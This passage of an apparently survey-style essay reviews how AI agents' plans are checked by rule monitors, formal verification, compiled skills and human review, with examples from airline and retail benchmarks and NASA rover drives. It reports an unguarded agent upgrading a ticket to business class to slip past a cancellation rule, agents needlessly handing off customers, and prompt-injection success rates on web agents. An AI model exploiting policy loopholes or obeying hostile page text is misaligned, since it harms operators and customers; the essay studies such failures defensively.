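The perfect conformance score is mostly a result of the design, because the monitor blocks violations of the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. The score shows that the monitor works but is little evidence that the rules were right. Without the monitor, agents with verified plans followed all the rules in only 80% of airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 58% with Gemini. Plans serve as guidance by default, so the agents could depart from them. An operator who wants to know the procedure in advance would need Soteria's strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans and blocks every other step.

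The gains in task success are more informative for operators, because they suggest that the benefits of a restriction can make up for its drawbacks. In the retail tasks, Opus without guardrails often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. With a plan that specified which change to make and when, it made the change every time. A shop whose agent hands off customers unnecessarily might therefore adopt checked plans just to complete more tasks.

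But the gains weren't uniform. In five runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best rule monitor 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On file and document tasks, Opus completed five fewer of the 43 tasks with Soteria than with no guardrails. Many of the rules for those tasks concerned good habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it. An operator who cared only about the finished document would have had a reason to switch the checks off.

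Cost is another reason. A retail task with Opus cost $0.64 with Soteria and $0.37 without guardrails. If that $0.27 difference held, checking the large retailer's 400,000 uncovered requests would cost an extra $108,000 a year. The retailer expected $0.75 of harm per generated plan, so checking would pay for itself if it prevented at least 36% of that harm.

Soteria also keeps a plan library. It gives the model sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding, which a model helped to write and Dafny checked in advance. With these sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning rounds produced a fully verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything from scratch. Checked generation was therefore most reliable in these experiments when the model combined sub-plans from a library.

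### Compiling a written skill once

A company that already has a written procedure may not need a new plan for every request. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that turns such a procedure, called a skill, into a program once, after which the program can be reused any number of times. One example skill protects medical records by requiring an agent to confirm that an outside company has signed the required agreement before sending it patient data. A model still has to judge whether a message contains patient data, but the compiled program won't send such data until the agreement has been confirmed.

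A model first extracts each requirement from the skill along with the passage it came from, and a second pass looks for omissions. The model then arranges the requirements into a graph of steps, branches and data. SIGIL checks the graph for errors such as a missing tool or a value that no earlier step supplies. Finally, fixed translation rules turn the graph into a program without using a model again.

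The tests covered 11 skills in legal and regulatory compliance and similar work, with three tasks per skill and three runs per task. Four models that read the skills as text satisfied an average of 26.2% to 54.0% of the applicable requirements. With programs that Claude Opus 5 had compiled, all four satisfied 100%, including the small Llama-3.1-8B. Programs compiled by two other models scored 96.4% to 100%. Three of the four models also used 21% to 45% fewer tokens, not counting the tokens used for compiling.

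GPT-5 judged the runs against lists of requirements that experts had reviewed, and it had access to both the program's structure and the agent's actions. Each combination had 99 runs, and even if they were independent, 99 without a lapse would be compatible with a lapse in about one run in 33. Only 83.7% of the mandatory requirements were built into the structure of the Opus-compiled programs. The rest remained instructions, which the models happened to follow.

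Dantanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that checking the graph can't establish that the compiler interpreted the skill correctly. One of the compiling models, GPT-5.6-Sol, lost 2.5% of the mandatory requirements. But a compiled program still belongs in a hand-verified library if a person reads it before anyone uses it. A refund clerk who can't program could write the plan for late gifts in plain English, have it compiled, and ask a colleague to review the result. The shop would then be more like the Sydney pathologists, who corrected their own rules, than like Digital, with its 14-week course.

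Programmers can also write the enforcing code themselves. In *Formal Skill*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a software-repair skill that doesn't let the agent finish until the tests have passed. They concede that including such code makes skills harder to write, and suggest that a model could produce it from a plain-language version of the skill.

### When a stored template no longer fits

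A fixed program can do harm if the world has changed since somebody wrote it. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about agents that operate a computer through its screen. A script that clicks where the "submit" button used to be may click on a pop-up instead.

In their system, a skill has two layers. The upper layer describes a strategy, with lessons from past failures and *risk guards*, which are conditions that must hold before the agent uses the skill. The lower layer contains templates for exact actions. If the current screen doesn't match a template, or the template keeps failing, a model works out the action from the description. The agent writes all the skills itself while exploring.

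Reviewers found that one of the 46 skills the system had learned broke the safety policies of a benchmark for web agents. Two rival methods, which learn mainly from successful attempts, produced 17 unsafe skills out of 39 and 12 out of 16. In another test, attacks using hostile text on web pages succeeded 1.2% of the time against the full system and 10.8% of the time when the researchers removed the guards and lessons. Removing the templates changed neither the attacks' success rate nor the share of tasks completed.

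That last result weakens the case for stored action sequences, at least in this setting, because the agent did just as well when a model composed every action, as long as it kept the warnings. But a model also decides whether a guard applies, so this check is much weaker than Soteria's monitor. Chen and colleagues report that the guards could still miss kinds of risk the agent hadn't encountered while learning. The refund shop could sensibly use this combination to find a button on a delivery company's redesigned website, but it would be reckless to use it to decide how much money to send.

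### The route plans for a Mars rover

A command to a Mars rover has higher stakes than a refund and is harder to reverse, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive and nobody can pull the rover out of a sand trap. The rover Spirit drove into one in 2009 and never got out. Human drivers have therefore always planned each route in advance as a series of waypoints.

In December 2025 engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the Perseverance rover for NASA, had Claude write the plan for two of the rover's drives. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving, and how Claude studied orbital images, built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's own language. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance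 Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

The engineers also read the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. JPL says the route was created "without the input of human route planners", which fits Anthropic's account only if JPL means the first draft.

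These were one-off plans, but people checked them before the rover moved, so they had the same safeguards as plans in a hand-verified library. Checking every plan is practical for JPL because a rover needs at most a few a day, and worthwhile because a mistake could end the mission. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time they spend on planning. A retailer with 400,000 uncovered requests can't check plans this way, because reading one plan takes longer than having a clerk settle the request.

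Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would plan a bad one, but they show a likely way for checking by hand to erode. If the drivers find only minor faults in the next hundred plans, somebody will ask why they still read plans that pass the simulation. JPL hopes for drives of a kilometre or more with less work for operators. The change at the sand ripples is the best argument for continuing to read the plans, because it depended on information the planner didn't have.

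### Upkeep of rules, tool descriptions and simulators

Teams that check generated plans have to maintain whatever the checker relies on instead of the plans themselves. He and colleagues needed 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for the file and document tasks. Each set took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and correcting the model's draft, which is far less work than writing a plan for every kind of request. The large retailer's 204 plans cost $102,000 a year to maintain, so 33 rules would be cheaper if each cost less than about $3,100 a year to maintain.

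Rules can also make changes easier. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the manager edits one rule, and every plan generated afterwards has to comply. A program can recheck the stored plans too. Soteria limited Dafny to ten seconds per state, and a typical plan had eight states, so checking 204 plans would take at most about four and a half hours of computing. An operator that stores plans for common requests could use the same rules to maintain them with less work.

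The main danger is that an error in one rule affects every plan. He and colleagues found and corrected wrong and missing rules while they were auditing their results, and at least two gaps seem to remain in the published list. The airline's policy compensates passengers with $100 each for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The rule on amounts accepts either figure without checking which applies, so a family of four could get $400 for a delay instead of $200. (The published notation is abbreviated, and the rules in the software may be stricter.)

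The second gap involves a loophole that an agent without guardrails used. The customer's ticket didn't qualify for cancellation, so the agent upgraded it to business class, which did qualify, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit this workaround. But none of the 24 rules clearly forbids it, as long as the agent checks that no flight has been flown and looks up the reservation again after the upgrade.

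New tools create further gaps. Twelve of the 33 retail rules cover six actions, with one rule per action requiring the agent to identify the customer first and another requiring it to look up the order first. If the shop adds a tool for issuing gift cards and nobody writes the matching rules, a generated plan may issue gift cards to people it hasn't identified. In a hand-verified library, the new tool would stay unused until somebody wrote a plan for it. Operators can get the same protection by banning every tool that has no rules yet.

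Tool descriptions go out of date, just like the assumptions behind stored plans. Soteria would detect a status code that the tool's contract didn't list, as with the Boston hospital's renumbered drug. It wouldn't detect the delivery company's premature "returned" marks, because only their meaning would have changed. A simulator needs maintenance for the same reason. JPL uses its simulation every day, so people have many chances to see where it doesn't match the rover. A team that built a simulated bank and used it twice a year would find a mismatch much later.

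Some researchers avoid the work by having a model maintain the checks. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to extract the required steps from a skill's text, then monitors whether an agent follows them. In one example, an agent repeating an economics task it had earlier completed correctly failed to convert data recorded at different intervals to a common frequency. The system prompts the agent to replan when it departs from the procedure, and it improved the average success rate on 15 skills by 24.1%. It also uses records of earlier runs to revise its guidance. This helps reliability, but if a shop applied the method to its refund rules, nobody would have checked those rules either.

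### Cheap proofs of the wrong thing

Until recently, formal proofs took so much work that most operators avoided them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, described formal verification as a fringe pursuit and expected AI to bring it into the mainstream. The work required has since fallen sharply.

The best evidence comes from mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The rewrite took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code. It uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. One was in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton,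 Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, avoided it by taking another route. Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) reports that a month earlier, Claude had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days.

Checking software has become cheaper too. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes an agent that writes formal specifications for a program and verifies it for about $0.62. It contrasts this with a real project to verify a parser, which took five months by hand, though the two jobs weren't the same size. Larger projects still cost more. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole verified software projects. Set-ups using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent about $0.50 to $0.64 for each requirement they met, but each finished only two projects, and the cost per finished project was $317 to $464.

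People also did a lot of work when agents verified the core of xv6, a small operating system. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the subscriptions cost less than $3,000, but that the two researchers wrote 6,058 prompts. At five minutes each, the prompts would have taken about 500 hours. Most were brief requests to finish a proof. In the long ones, the researchers told the agents which abstraction to use or rejected one the agents had proposed.

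A refund plan with eight states is tiny compared with any of these, so the effort of proving things about it is no longer a serious obstacle. Stating what to prove is harder. Mathematicians agreed on the statement of the classification long before anyone formalised it, but there is no such agreement on what a shop owes a customer whose lamp arrived too late for a wedding. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) concludes that even after a machine checks the proof, people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant.

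Skilled people leave needed properties out of specifications even when correctness is the project's main goal. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One encoder passed every proof but worked for only one of its possible settings. In a summary of one such failure, the proof was correct, "but the relevant property had never been specified". Ordinary tests and human review of the specifications caught defects that the prover had missed.

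In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), is more optimistic. In his view, good engineers know what they want to build, but proving it correct takes too much work. That seems right for much of a refund policy. "Never repay more than the customer paid" is easy to state, and an experienced engineer might have spotted the slip in the faulty version earlier in this section. His view is less convincing for the burning heater, because nobody at the shop had thought about safety recalls.

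Models can help write the rules, but they don't yet reliably identify what people intended. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports early successes, including cases where one well-chosen rule about a whole component replaced hundreds of small ones and made review manageable. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models received a written requirement and a program that might contain errors. When the program was wrong, they often wrote specifications that were too weak or that copied its mistake. Similarly, if a shop asked a model to infer its refund rules from five existing plans, the resulting rules could permit the double refund.

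The manager could instead have the model search for plans that obey all her rules but still look wrong, such as the upgrade to business class or two payments after one lookup. She would read the strangest ones and tighten the rules. She would be reviewing plans by hand again, but perhaps a few dozen a year instead of one for every unusual customer.
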